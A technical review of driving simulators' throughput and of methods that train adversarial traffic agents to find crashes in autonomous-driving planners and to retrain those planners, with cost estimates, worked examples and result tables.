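Wu and colleagues report that TerraZero runs 1.3 million agent steps per second on one server GPU and 2.8 million on eight. Eight GPUs are only 2.2 times as fast as one. TerraZero simulates the traffic on CPUs and uses the GPU for the neural network, so the CPUs may be limiting its speed.

In 2026, Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues reported 10.5 million steps per second on eight of NVIDIA's newer RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs in *Announcing OpenGigaflow*. OpenGigaflow is an open-source reproduction of GIGAFLOW, and the team says it matches the original training recipe on one GPU instead of eight. The reported speed is consistent with that, since an eighth of it is 1.3 million steps per second, enough to run a trillion steps in about nine days. Some of the gain comes from the newer hardware, and the comparison with TerraZero uses that system's published figure,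 which was measured on other GPUs.

Developers usually measure the speed of their own simulators, but Wu and colleagues also ran two rival systems on their own machines. One was PufferDrive. Its developers, Emerge Lab (2025) at New York University, report 300,000 steps per second on one GPU.

| Simulator | Hardware | Agent steps per second | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUDrive, headline figure | One GPU | About 1 million | Its developers |
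| GPUDrive | One server GPU | 22,000 | Wu and colleagues |
| Waymax | One server GPU | 319,000 | Its developers |
| PufferDrive | One GPU | 300,000 | Emerge Lab |
| PufferDrive | One consumer GPU | 320,000 | Wu and colleagues |
| PufferDrive | One server GPU | 745,000 | Wu and colleagues |
| GIGAFLOW, no filtering | Eight GPUs | 530,000 | Its developers |
| GIGAFLOW, with filtering | Eight GPUs | 1.2 million | Its developers |
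| TerraZero | One server GPU | 1.3 million | Its developers |
| TerraZero | Eight server GPUs | 2.8 million | Its developers |
| OpenGigaflow | Eight newer GPUs | 10.5 million | Its developers |

GIGAFLOW appears twice because its paper reports two speeds, 1.2 million steps per second (4.4 billion an hour) with advantage filtering and 530,000 without it. Wu and colleagues evidently used the unfiltered speed in their published comparison, which makes TerraZero 5.3 times as fast as GIGAFLOW. TerraZero is only 2.3 times as fast as GIGAFLOW with filtering, which is how GIGAFLOW normally runs. The larger ratio overstates TerraZero's advantage because TerraZero also concentrates its learning on the most informative samples.

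The reported speed of GPUDrive, the simulator that Cornelisse and colleagues used, drops from about a million steps per second to 22,000. The higher figure comes from heavily batched rollouts with the simulator running at full speed. Some figures for GPUDrive also count every agent in the scene, including parked cars, which add to the total with almost no extra computation. *SceneFactory* quotes a peak of 2.3 million for GPUDrive and separates such totals from counts of the agents that a policy controls. Wu and colleagues instead link the drop to GPUDrive's lack of pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights, which is puzzling because a simulator with less to model should run faster.

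The training run completed two billion steps in 24 hours, or about 23,000 per second including learning. That is very close to the 22,000 that Wu and colleagues measured, so a tester can plan with roughly that speed. The headline figure is about 40 times too high for training.

PufferDrive's figures are more reliable, since its developers and a competitor measured similar speeds. According to Emerge Lab, training in PufferDrive reaches a near-perfect score on 10,000 Waymo scenes in about 15 minutes on one GPU. At 300,000 steps per second, that is at most 270 million steps. Compared with the GPUDrive run that took a day, the simulator is 13 times as fast and training takes about a seventh as many steps. The two projects may not define their scores identically, so the comparison of step counts is rough.

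### When the planner is the slow part

In all of these runs, the traffic is controlled by a small network that the researchers built and can run in very large batches. A black-box planner is a separate program that usually handles one scene at a time, and a tester without its code or weights cannot combine a thousand copies into one batched calculation.

Suppose an adversary needs 2 billion agent steps, as in the run by Cornelisse and colleagues, and 20 adversaries share each scene with one planner. Each step of a scene then yields 20 agent steps and requires one planner call. If a call takes 50 milliseconds,

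2,000,000,000 / 20 = 100,000,000 planner calls
100,000,000 × 0.05 seconds = 5,000,000 seconds, or 58 days.

One thousand parallel copies of the planner would finish the run in 1.4 hours. TerraZero could simulate the traffic for the same run in 26 minutes on one GPU, at 65,000 scene steps per second, but the tester would need 3,250 copies of the planner to keep up. With one copy, the run would take 58 days, and a simulator as fast as OpenGigaflow would shorten it by about 22 minutes.

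The 50 milliseconds is a plausible assumption. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) describes the AlpaSim challenge, a competition for end-to-end driving systems that KE:SAI, a research group, runs with NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong's OpenDriveLab. Entrants aim to produce ten plans a second within 16 GiB of GPU memory. That allows 100 milliseconds per plan, though this is a target and not a measured speed. A planner that used the full 100 milliseconds would need 116 days on one process, or 2.8 hours on 1,000. The organisers introduced the limits because systems could score well on an earlier benchmark while taking too long to produce a plan, so some research planners are slower still.

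Memory also adds to the cost. A planner that fills the 16 GiB would fit twice on a 40 GB card of the kind used for GIGAFLOW, so 1,000 copies would occupy 500 cards. Running them for 2.8 hours would take about 1,400 GPU-hours, or more if the two planners on a card slow each other down. That is 58 times what the day-long self-play run used. GIGAFLOW's costs imply a price of at most $4.50 per GPU-hour, so the planner calls would cost up to about $6,000 and the self-play run about $110. Running many copies costs less with a rule-based planner that needs no GPU.

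Several details of the set-up move the total by large factors:

- **How often each side decides.** If adversaries act every 0.3 seconds, as in GIGAFLOW, and the planner replans every 0.1, each scene step needs three planner calls and the 58 days become 174. Calling the planner less often would save time, but it would also slow the planner's reactions and produce crashes that the real system would avoid.
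- **How many adversaries learn.** With one adversary per scene, 2 billion agent steps need 2 billion calls, or more than three years on one process. Twenty adversaries cut the number of calls, but most of the 20 are too far from the ego vehicle to learn much about attacking it.
- **How long the training has to be.** A single attacker that trains for 10 million steps, like those of Qiu and colleagues, needs 10 million calls, which take 5.8 days on one process and 8 minutes on 1,000.

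Parallel copies also delay each other if all 1,000 scenes advance together, because every step lasts as long as its slowest planner call. If one call in 1,000 takes 500 milliseconds instead of 50, a step with 1,000 calls has a 63 per cent chance of including a slow one. The average step then takes 334 milliseconds, and the 1.4 hours become 9.3. Letting each scene run at its own pace avoids most of the delay but makes the training program more complicated.

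Advantage filtering doesn't avoid planner calls, because the program can calculate a step's advantage only after the planner has responded. A replay buffer helps because the adversary can learn from each planner call many times, while PPO normally discards a batch after one round of updates.

### Planners that need cameras

A planner that drives from camera images needs a simulator that can render them. Thirty frames per second is a reasonable example of the speeds Wu and colleagues give for CARLA. At that rate, rendering one image per planner call adds 33 milliseconds, or 39 days over 100 million calls. Rendering six cameras one after another would add 231 days. Only the ego vehicle needs images, since the adversaries can still read positions directly from the simulator.

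Cusumano-Towner and colleagues expect each step of self-play to require substantially more computing with photorealistic images, though they point out that more machines can keep the waiting time the same. Getting those machines is the obstacle for a small team, so KE:SAI and its partners run the official AlpaSim tests on their own computers. Entrants submit their driving system as a container, a sealed package that the organisers can run. Each team gets the same fixed number of official submissions, too few for an adversary to learn much.

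*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes Gigapixel, a simulator that reduces the computing needed for images by drawing each scene from the driver's viewpoint as plain boxes and lines. It reaches about 50,000 agent steps per second, far more than CARLA but well below TerraZero. Even at that speed, reinforcement learning directly from the images needs too many samples for a large network. The project therefore trains its image-based drivers with DAgger, in which the learner drives and an expert supplies the right action for each situation the learner gets into.

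Gigapixel reduces the computing needed to train new drivers that use images. It helps a black-box tester much less, because a planner trained on real camera footage would probably misread scenes made of plain boxes, and a crash caused by strange images would be weak evidence about its driving.

### Spending planner calls carefully

A typical planner takes thousands of times more computing per decision than learned traffic, so a tester can do most of the training without the planner and call it only at the end. The budget below still assumes 50 milliseconds per planner call.

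1. Train general traffic by self-play, or download it. Cornelisse and colleagues and Charraut and colleagues have both released trained agents. This stage makes no planner calls.
2. Train the adversary against a fast stand-in, such as one of those learned drivers. At TerraZero's speed, 2 billion agent steps take 26 minutes, again without a planner call.
3. Continue training against the real planner for a million scene steps. On 20 copies of the planner, this takes 42 minutes.
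4. Measure the result on 1,000 new scenes of nine seconds each. At ten plans per second, that is 90,000 calls, or 75 minutes on a single copy.

The total is about 1.1 million calls, roughly 1 per cent of the 100 million needed to train against the planner throughout. A scheme that also trains the planner would have to repeat stage 3 in every round.

The plan depends on stage 3 being short, but the evidence for that is indirect. Cornelisse and colleagues found that their agents coped only partly with scenes unlike those in the training set, but became nearly perfect in them after a few minutes of extra training. Those agents were learning to drive better, not to defeat a planner. An adversary may need longer to unlearn an attack that worked on the stand-in and find one that works on the planner.

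A poor stand-in can also misdirect the whole search. The scenes that Wang and colleagues built against a simple imitation learner did not transfer to a stronger system, and a million steps may be too few for an adversary to recover from a bad starting point. If the stand-in brakes late and the planner does not, the adversary will start stage 3 by braking suddenly in front of cars that can stop in time.

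Training against several different stand-ins reduces this risk and takes only a little more simulator time. The tester can also check the stand-in before stage 3 by replaying a sample of its crash scenes with the real planner in the ego vehicle. Two hundred nine-second scenes need 18,000 planner calls, which take 15 minutes on one copy. If the planner crashes in a fair share of the scenes, stage 3 has a useful starting point. If it crashes in almost none, the tester should find a stand-in that behaves more like the planner or move more of the budget to training against the planner itself.

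## Does training against the adversaries make a planner drive better?

In the published experiments, planners trained against adversaries usually crashed less than before, and most of those tested in ordinary traffic drove at least as well there as before. It is less clear that they needed adversaries, because planners trained for far longer in varied traffic without deliberate attacks also drive well.

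### A game with two learners

Researchers write this training as a game:

max over π, min over ψ, of J(π, ψ).

Here π is the planner's policy, ψ is the adversary's, and J is the planner's average total reward when it drives against that adversary. For any given planner, the adversary looks for the traffic behavior that makes J lowest. The developer wants the planner whose lowest J is highest. The adversary has to stay within plausible driving, since otherwise it would lower J simply by ramming the planner's car.

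If the planner and the adversary learn at the same time, training may never settle. Suppose x measures how far the planner leans towards guarding its left side, and y how far the adversary leans towards attacking from the left, with negative values for the right. The planner's score is x · y, so it gains by guarding the side under attack, and the adversary gains by attacking the other side. The balance point is x = y = 0. Training starts at x = 1 and y = 0, and at each update the planner adds 0.1y to x while the adversary subtracts 0.1x from y. The pair then circles the balance point, and its distance from that point grows by 0.5 per cent per update, from 1 at the start to 1.6 after 100 updates and 12 after 500. This happens even though both players follow their gradients correctly, because each responds to its opponent's position before the latest update. Smaller steps slow the growth but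 don't stop it.

Training one side to completion before the other avoids this spiral, but the planner can forget earlier defenses. For example, it learns to guard the left, the adversary switches to attacks from the right, and the planner then learns to guard the right and forgets the left.

### How a planner becomes overcautious

A planner can also survive attacks by driving too cautiously everywhere. Suppose the reward is 1 for passing a slower car and 0.8 for staying behind it, and a crash subtracts 10. Passing ends in a crash in 0.1 per cent of ordinary scenes and in 10 per cent of scenes with an adversary. If adversaries appear in a share s of the training scenes, the average reward for passing is 0.99 − 0.99s, so staying behind is better once s exceeds 19 per cent. A planner that cannot tell the two kinds of scene apart will then stay behind on real roads too, where almost nobody attacks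 it.

Scenes in which the planner cannot avoid a crash make this worse, as the Waabi experiments showed. Developers therefore mix ordinary scenes into the training, penalise the planner for drifting from its earlier behaviour, or remove the unavoidable crashes.

### What a tester without the weights can do

Training against the adversaries requires a planner that can be retrained. A tester with only query access can find crash scenes but cannot change the planner, so the planner's owner decides what to do with them. If the planner consists of hand-written rules, the owner has to change the rules or their settings by hand.

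It is better to give the planner's owner the adversary as well as recordings of its crashes, so that the owner can retrain the planner against an opponent that reacts.

### Five cycles on a two-lane highway

*CRASH* (Kulkarni, Zhang and Behl, 2024) trains one adversary and one ego vehicle in turns on a simulated two-lane highway. The adversary learned by deep Q-learning, with a reward of 400 for a collision and smaller rewards for closing in on the ego vehicle. After training, it crashed into the ego vehicle in 97 per cent of runs when a rule-based planner was driving and in 90 per cent when a learned planner was. Only the learned planner was then trained against the adversary, a step the researchers call safety hardening.

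In each of five cycles, they trained the adversary against a frozen planner and then trained the planner against a frozen adversary. They compared three ways of choosing the frozen opponent: the latest version, a random draw from all earlier versions, or a draw that favoured strong opponents, ranked by the Elo system used in chess. The table shows how often each version of the planner crashed, averaged over the five adversaries from the same experiment.

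| Planner | Latest opponent (%) | Random earlier opponent (%) | Strong opponents favoured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before hardening | 60 | 64 | 56 |
| After cycle 1 | 58 | 43 | 48 |
| After cycle 2 | 33 | 38 | 35 |
| After cycle 3 | 59 | 45 | 52 |
| After cycle 4 | 66 | 33 | 48 |
| After cycle 5 | 52 | 38 | 58 |

Training only against the latest opponent led to forgetting. The final planner crashed in 20 per cent of runs against the adversary it had just trained against and in 58 to 62 per cent against the four before it. Drawing opponents at random worked best, cutting the crash rate from 64 to 38 per cent, a drop of 26 percentage points that the paper reports as "26%". Most of the drop came in the first cycle, and the planner was no better after the fifth cycle than after the second. Each figure is based on 500 runs, so differences of up to about six points may be due to chance.

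The remaining 38 per cent is hard to interpret because the adversary earned a reward for any collision. In one early experiment it learned to speed up and hit the ego vehicle from behind, which a planner can do little about. Kulkarni and colleagues also tested the hardened planners only against adversaries, so nobody knows whether they became overcautious.

### An adversary that attacks the whole reward

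An adversary trained only to cause crashes gets no reward for causing other bad driving, such as stalling at an intersection or leaving the road. ADV-0, the method in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, gives the adversary the negative of the planner's entire reward, so the adversary benefits from anything that lowers it.

A traffic model trained on recorded driving generates several possible paths for the adversary's car. The program estimates the planner's return Ĵ for each path and picks a path with probability proportional to exp(−Ĵ/τ), where τ is a temperature. Suppose three paths have estimated returns of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. At τ = 0.1, the program picks them 4, 26 and 70 per cent of the time. At τ = 5 it picks all three about equally often, and as τ approaches 0 it almost always picks the third, which is the worst for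 the planner. Training at τ = 0.1 produced the best planners in the experiments. The researchers suspect that always choosing the worst case overwhelms the planner early in training.

Estimating Ĵ by simulation would need a planner run for every candidate path. ADV-0 instead compares each path with the routes that the planner recently drove in the same scene, and calculates from the geometry whether the two cars would have collided and how far the planner would have got. This makes the attacks slightly weaker but needs far fewer planner runs, which is useful when the planner is slow. The planner's average return was 29.9 against paths chosen this way and 27.6 against paths chosen by full simulation.

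The program also trains the traffic model on pairs of candidate paths, making the more damaging path in each pair more probable while penalising departures from the original model. It draws new pairs as the planner improves, so the attacks keep targeting the planner's current weaknesses.

The researchers trained planners in the MetaDrive simulator on Waymo scenes, using six reinforcement learning algorithms with five random seeds each. The table gives average crash rates in recorded traffic and across five kinds of test traffic, four of which included attackers.

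| Traffic used in training | Crashes in recorded traffic (%) | Crashes across all five tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | 15.9 | 24.0 |
| ADV-0 with a traffic model that does not learn | 16.7 | 25.8 |
| CAT, an earlier method that picks likely collisions | 18.3 | 27.9 |
| Hand-written attacks | 20.1 | 28.7 |
| Recorded traffic only | 20.9 | 32.0 |

Training against attacks also reduced crashes in ordinary recorded traffic. Planners trained with ADV-0 completed 74 per cent of their routes there, against 69 per cent for those trained only on recordings, so they did not become safer by staying still. Letting the adversary learn added little, however. About six points of the eight-point improvement across all tests remained when the traffic model stayed fixed and the program only chose among the model's paths.

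ADV-0 also improved two existing planners that had learned by imitating human drivers. After fine-tuning, the crash rate fell from 35.7 to 26.3 per cent for PlanTF and from 39.6 to 30.5 per cent for SMART.

The paper proves that an idealised version of this game converges and gives a lower bound on the planner's return in real traffic. The bound is the return under attack minus γ · V · √2/(1 − γ) · √D, where γ is the discount on future rewards, V is the largest possible value of a scene and D measures how far the adversary's behaviour differs from normal traffic. At a typical γ of 0.99, even a small D of 0.01 makes the subtracted term 14 times V. The bound then guarantees nothing, so the case for the method rests on the experiments.

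### Adversarial World Modeling

Nie and colleagues play only one round to avoid training against an opponent that keeps changing. Their method, Adversarial World Modeling, starts from Plan-R1, a planner that builds its path from a list of 1,024 short movements, much as a language model builds a sentence from words. The "world model" is the learned traffic model that controls all the other road users.

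Stage A trains the traffic model while Plan-R1 stays frozen. The program gives each road user a role, background or attacker. The network adds a learned vector to its internal representation of each attacker. This vector is zero for background road users, so a scene with no attackers starts out as ordinary traffic.

At most two road users may attack. A scene with 20 cars has 20 possible single attackers and 190 possible pairs, too many to try them all each time. The method first runs the scene with no attackers, scores how threatening each car looks, and shortlists up to five. One small network picks the main attacker, another picks a partner, and a third predicts whether the partner would do any extra damage. The method used a pair in 34 per cent of scenes.

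Using the adaptive method as traffic lowered Plan-R1's score from 75.9 to 71.7. A single attacker lowered it only to 74.4. Forcing a pair every time lowered it to 69.6 but made the simulated paths much less like recorded driving. The limit therefore makes the traffic more realistic but the attacks somewhat weaker.

### Working out which attacker deserves the credit

When two cars attack together, the program has to work out how much each contributed. Nie and colleagues rerun the scene with one attacker switched back to the background role, then with both switched back. Suppose the planner's score is

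- 0.90 when both cars drive normally,
- 0.80 when only car A attacks,
- 0.85 when only car B attacks,
- 0.40 when both attack.

When car B attacks alone, it lowers the planner's score only slightly, from 0.90 to 0.85. When both cars attack, the score is 0.40. If B stopped while A continued, the score would rise to 0.80, so B's individual credit is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. By the same reasoning, A's is 0.85 − 0.40 = 0.45. The team's credit is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. Each car's reward is a weighted sum of its individual credit and the team's credit. With equal weights, A receives 0.475 and B receives 0.45.

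Car C, which joins an attack without affecting it, would have an individual credit of 0 but still receive half the team's credit. This does no harm on average, because C receives the same reward whatever it does, so the reward does not favour any particular action. The subtracted scores act as baselines in the policy gradient. When the researchers gave every attacker the same scene-wide reward instead, Plan-R1's score fell to 75.1, barely below its score in ordinary traffic.

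### Could the planner in stage A be a black box?

Stage A leaves Plan-R1's weights fixed and trains the adversary by policy gradient, so in principle an outside planner could take Plan-R1's place.

Two obstacles remain. The first is that the adversary and Plan-R1 come from the same pretrained model and share its list of movements. An outside planner's paths would have to be translated into that list, and the adversary would start with less in common with its target. The second is the number of planner calls. Stage A uses 90,000 scenes, four rollouts per scene and up to eight passes through the data, or up to 2.9 million eight-second rollouts. A planner that replans ten times a second would have to be called up to 230 million times. At 50 milliseconds per call, that would take 133 days on one copy of the planner or 3.2 hours on 1,000 copies. The reruns used to assign credit would add as many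 as three rollouts for every attack by a pair.

Stage B cannot use a black box at all, because it changes the planner's weights.

### Training the planner on its worst cases

In stage B the adversary is frozen, and the planner drives every scene in ordinary traffic, against one attacker, and against two. Under attack, the planner's loss depends on how much worse it does than the original Plan-R1 in the same situation, so scenes that are hard for any driver do not dominate the loss.

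The training also gives extra weight to rare, severe failures. Suppose the program gives the pair attack a probability of 0.1, and the planner does worse against the pair than against the single attacker. The method averages only the worst quarter of outcomes, which raises the pair's weight from 0.1 to 0.1/0.25 = 0.4. To discourage overcaution, the training also penalizes the planner if its behaviour in ordinary traffic drifts from Plan-R1's or its score there falls.

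The table compares the planner before and after training, with the rule-based PDM-Closed for reference. Test14-hard is a set of difficult nuPlan scenes, and Test14-random is an ordinary sample. In non-reactive tests the other cars replay recordings, and in reactive tests they respond to the planner's driving.

| Test | Plan-R1 | After training | PDM-Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test14-random, non-reactive | 91.23 | 91.24 | 90.05 |
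| Test14-random, reactive | 90.04 | 90.71 | 91.64 |
| Test14-hard, non-reactive | 77.45 | 80.05 | 65.08 |
| Test14-hard, reactive | 77.20 | 78.48 | 75.19 |
| InterPlan | 56.64 | 58.74 | 69.64 |
| InterPlan-LongTail | 34.89 | 40.70 | 45.93 |

The gains are largest in difficult scenes, at 2.60 points on the non-reactive Test14-hard and 5.81 on InterPlan-LongTail, and performance in ordinary driving did not drop. The rule-based planner PDM-Closed still did better than the adversarially trained planner on both InterPlan sets.

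Nie and colleagues built InterPlan-LongTail themselves from ten base scenes, each with eight variations involving pedestrians. Plan-R1 got the same score, 33.30, on three of those variations, which differ only in how the surrounding drivers behave. The 80 scenes therefore provide less evidence than 80 independent scenes would.

The planner needed the extra weight on severe failures to beat Plan-R1 on the non-reactive Test14-hard. Without it, the score was 77.40. Removing the protection for ordinary driving instead raised that score slightly, to 80.20, but cut the reactive Test14-random score from 90.71 to 88.60. The planner also made less progress in ordinary traffic, which is a mild form of the overcaution problem.

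### The cost of updating both sides together

The researchers also ran the game without separating the stages, repeating each scheme with three random seeds.

| Training scheme | Relative GPU time | Stable runs | Test14-hard, non-reactive | Test14-random, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner only, no adversary | 0.62 | 3 of 3 | 77.45 | 90.04 |
| Both updated in one loop | 2.35 | 2 of 3 | 78.30 | 89.30 |
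| Short joint phase, then frozen adversary | 1.45 | 3 of 3 | 79.30 | 90.20 |
| Two separate stages | 1.00 | 3 of 3 | 80.05 | 90.71 |

Updating both sides in one loop took 2.35 times as much computing as the two-stage method, one run in three failed, and the resulting planner was worse than Plan-R1 in ordinary reactive traffic. This is consistent with the instability expected from the simple left–right game. The planner-only row has the same scores as Plan-R1 in the main comparison, so it may be the starting planner and is weak evidence of what extra training without attackers would achieve.

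The two-stage method has a proof too, but it covers only planners that stay close to the reference. For a rollout of 16 decisions, the error bound exceeds the range of possible scores once the planner's choice probabilities differ from the reference's by more than about six percentage points. Freezing the adversary is a sensible approximation that worked in all three runs, and the proof adds little to that evidence.

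### An attack that slows planners down

The adversary that Nie and colleagues trained lowered the mean score of seven planners by less than three points when used as their traffic. Two of the seven were Plan-R1 and its retrained version, so only five came from outside the Plan-R1 family.

The attackers mainly delayed the planners. Averaged over the seven planners, the progress score fell by 4.6 points and the score for keeping a safe time to collision fell by 3.6, but the collision score fell by only 0.4. The collision score rose slightly for two planners, from 87.68 to 88.97 for PDM-Closed and from 86.21 to 86.95 for PlanTF. The attackers often held planners up or crowded them without hitting them. This makes them useful for testing comfort and progress, but a tester looking for crashes would find few new ones.

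The simulator's checks may explain part of this. They rejected about half of the adversary's proposed movements, compared with 6 per cent in normal traffic, and replaced them with ordinary driving, often just as the adversary was attacking.

The retrained planner lost 3.14 points under attack, compared with 4.15 for Plan-R1. Its collision score fell from 93.38 to 91.54, the largest drop among the seven planners. Even so, only PLUTO, another learned planner, had a higher collision score under attack. In the same test with ordinary traffic, the retrained planner had a better collision score than Plan-R1 (93.38 against 89.15) but made less progress (83.60 against 87.93). Some of its safety therefore came from driving more slowly or waiting longer, despite the protection for ordinary driving.

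### Solvable attacks in a useful order

Mei and colleagues tried to prevent overcaution by choosing better training scenes. Their system, AlignADV, first trains the attack generator to produce scenes in which a crash can be avoided. A rule-based expert that knows every other car's future path drives each proposed scene, and the scene counts as solvable if the expert completes at least 85 per cent of its route without a crash. Training then shifts the generator toward solvable attacks. The expert can brake or speed up but follows its lane, so this test rejects some scenes that a driver could escape by swerving. It also accepts some that no real driver would survive, because the expert knows in advance where the other cars will go.

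Only 606 attacks, about 4 per cent, were initially unsolvable, and this step reduced that number to 20. The attacks that remained after this step were just as close, with an average minimum time to collision of 0.58 seconds both before and after.

The second step chooses scenes to suit the planner's current ability. The program records the planner's actions in 149 fixed situations. A network uses this record, along with the planner's and two expert policies' ratings of the planner's intended actions, to predict the probability p that the planner will succeed in a scene, without simulating it. The program then samples each scene in proportion to 1 − p. If the planner has a 95 per cent chance in one scene and a 40 per cent chance in another, it practises the second 12 times as often. The predictions were good enough to be useful. In the tenth of scenes with the lowest predicted p, the planner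 failed 88.5 per cent of the time. This step needs the planner's internal value estimates, so an outside tester could not copy it unchanged.

The researchers trained on 382 Waymo scenes and tested on 98 others.

| Training scenes | Crashes, ordinary traffic (%) | Crashes under attack (%) | Route completed, ordinary traffic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 18.65 | 40.31 | 73.69 |
| Unrestricted attacks (CAT) | 15.95 | 35.77 | 75.73 |
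| Solvable attacks, random order | 14.79 | 33.27 | 77.84 |
| Solvable attacks, chosen by predicted ability | 11.80 | 31.37 | 79.30 |

The full system needed 564,274 training steps to bring the crash rate in ordinary traffic below 16 per cent, 40.6 per cent fewer than the 950,002 needed with unrestricted attacks. The full system's count excludes the simulation needed beforehand to train the generator and the predictor.

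Making the attacks solvable had a small effect by itself. The fall from 15.95 to 14.79 per cent is smaller than the variation between random seeds, as one might expect when only one attack in 25 was unsolvable. Choosing the right scenes mattered more, but the second and last rows differ by only about four of the 98 test scenes.

### Planners that never met a targeted attacker

Most of these experiments started with planners that drove poorly. Mei and colleagues trained for at most a million steps, and their best planner still crashed in 11.8 per cent of ordinary scenes. GIGAFLOW and Cornelisse and colleagues used far longer self-play runs and reached collision rates below half a per cent. The comparison is rough because the simulators and traffic differ, but the large gap suggests that such planners could gain more from much longer training in ordinary traffic than from better attacks.

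TerraZero also did well on its benchmarks. Like GIGAFLOW, it added difficult drivers or obstacles to the traffic, but neither system trained its driver against agents rewarded for making that driver fail. Their results therefore support training in varied and sometimes reckless traffic rather than uniformly polite traffic, but they don't show whether adding a deliberate attacker would help.

DriveZero (September 2026) found no consistent advantage for self-play over training a single car in mixed traffic. If this holds, the variety of the traffic may matter more than whether the other drivers are learning. The study compared ordinary self-play, so its result isn't direct evidence against training with targeted attackers.

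The evidence for training against attackers comes from smaller comparisons. The Waabi student collided less often in dangerous scenes than a student trained by ordinary self-play, while Marvi and colleagues' confusion reward brought little or no gain on Waymo scenes. Sharif and Marijan also retrained their CARLA policies against an adversary, but for only one round and with very little training.

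None of the four main studies in this section compared its method with a planner trained on varied self-play using the same amount of computing. A fair comparison would start both training methods from the same strong planner, then test the resulting planners in ordinary traffic and against attackers that neither had met. It would need about 58,000 scenes per planner to distinguish GIGAFLOW's Waymax collision rate of 0.42 per cent from a rate of 0.32 per cent, at 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power. That is more scenes than GIGAFLOW's evaluation used.
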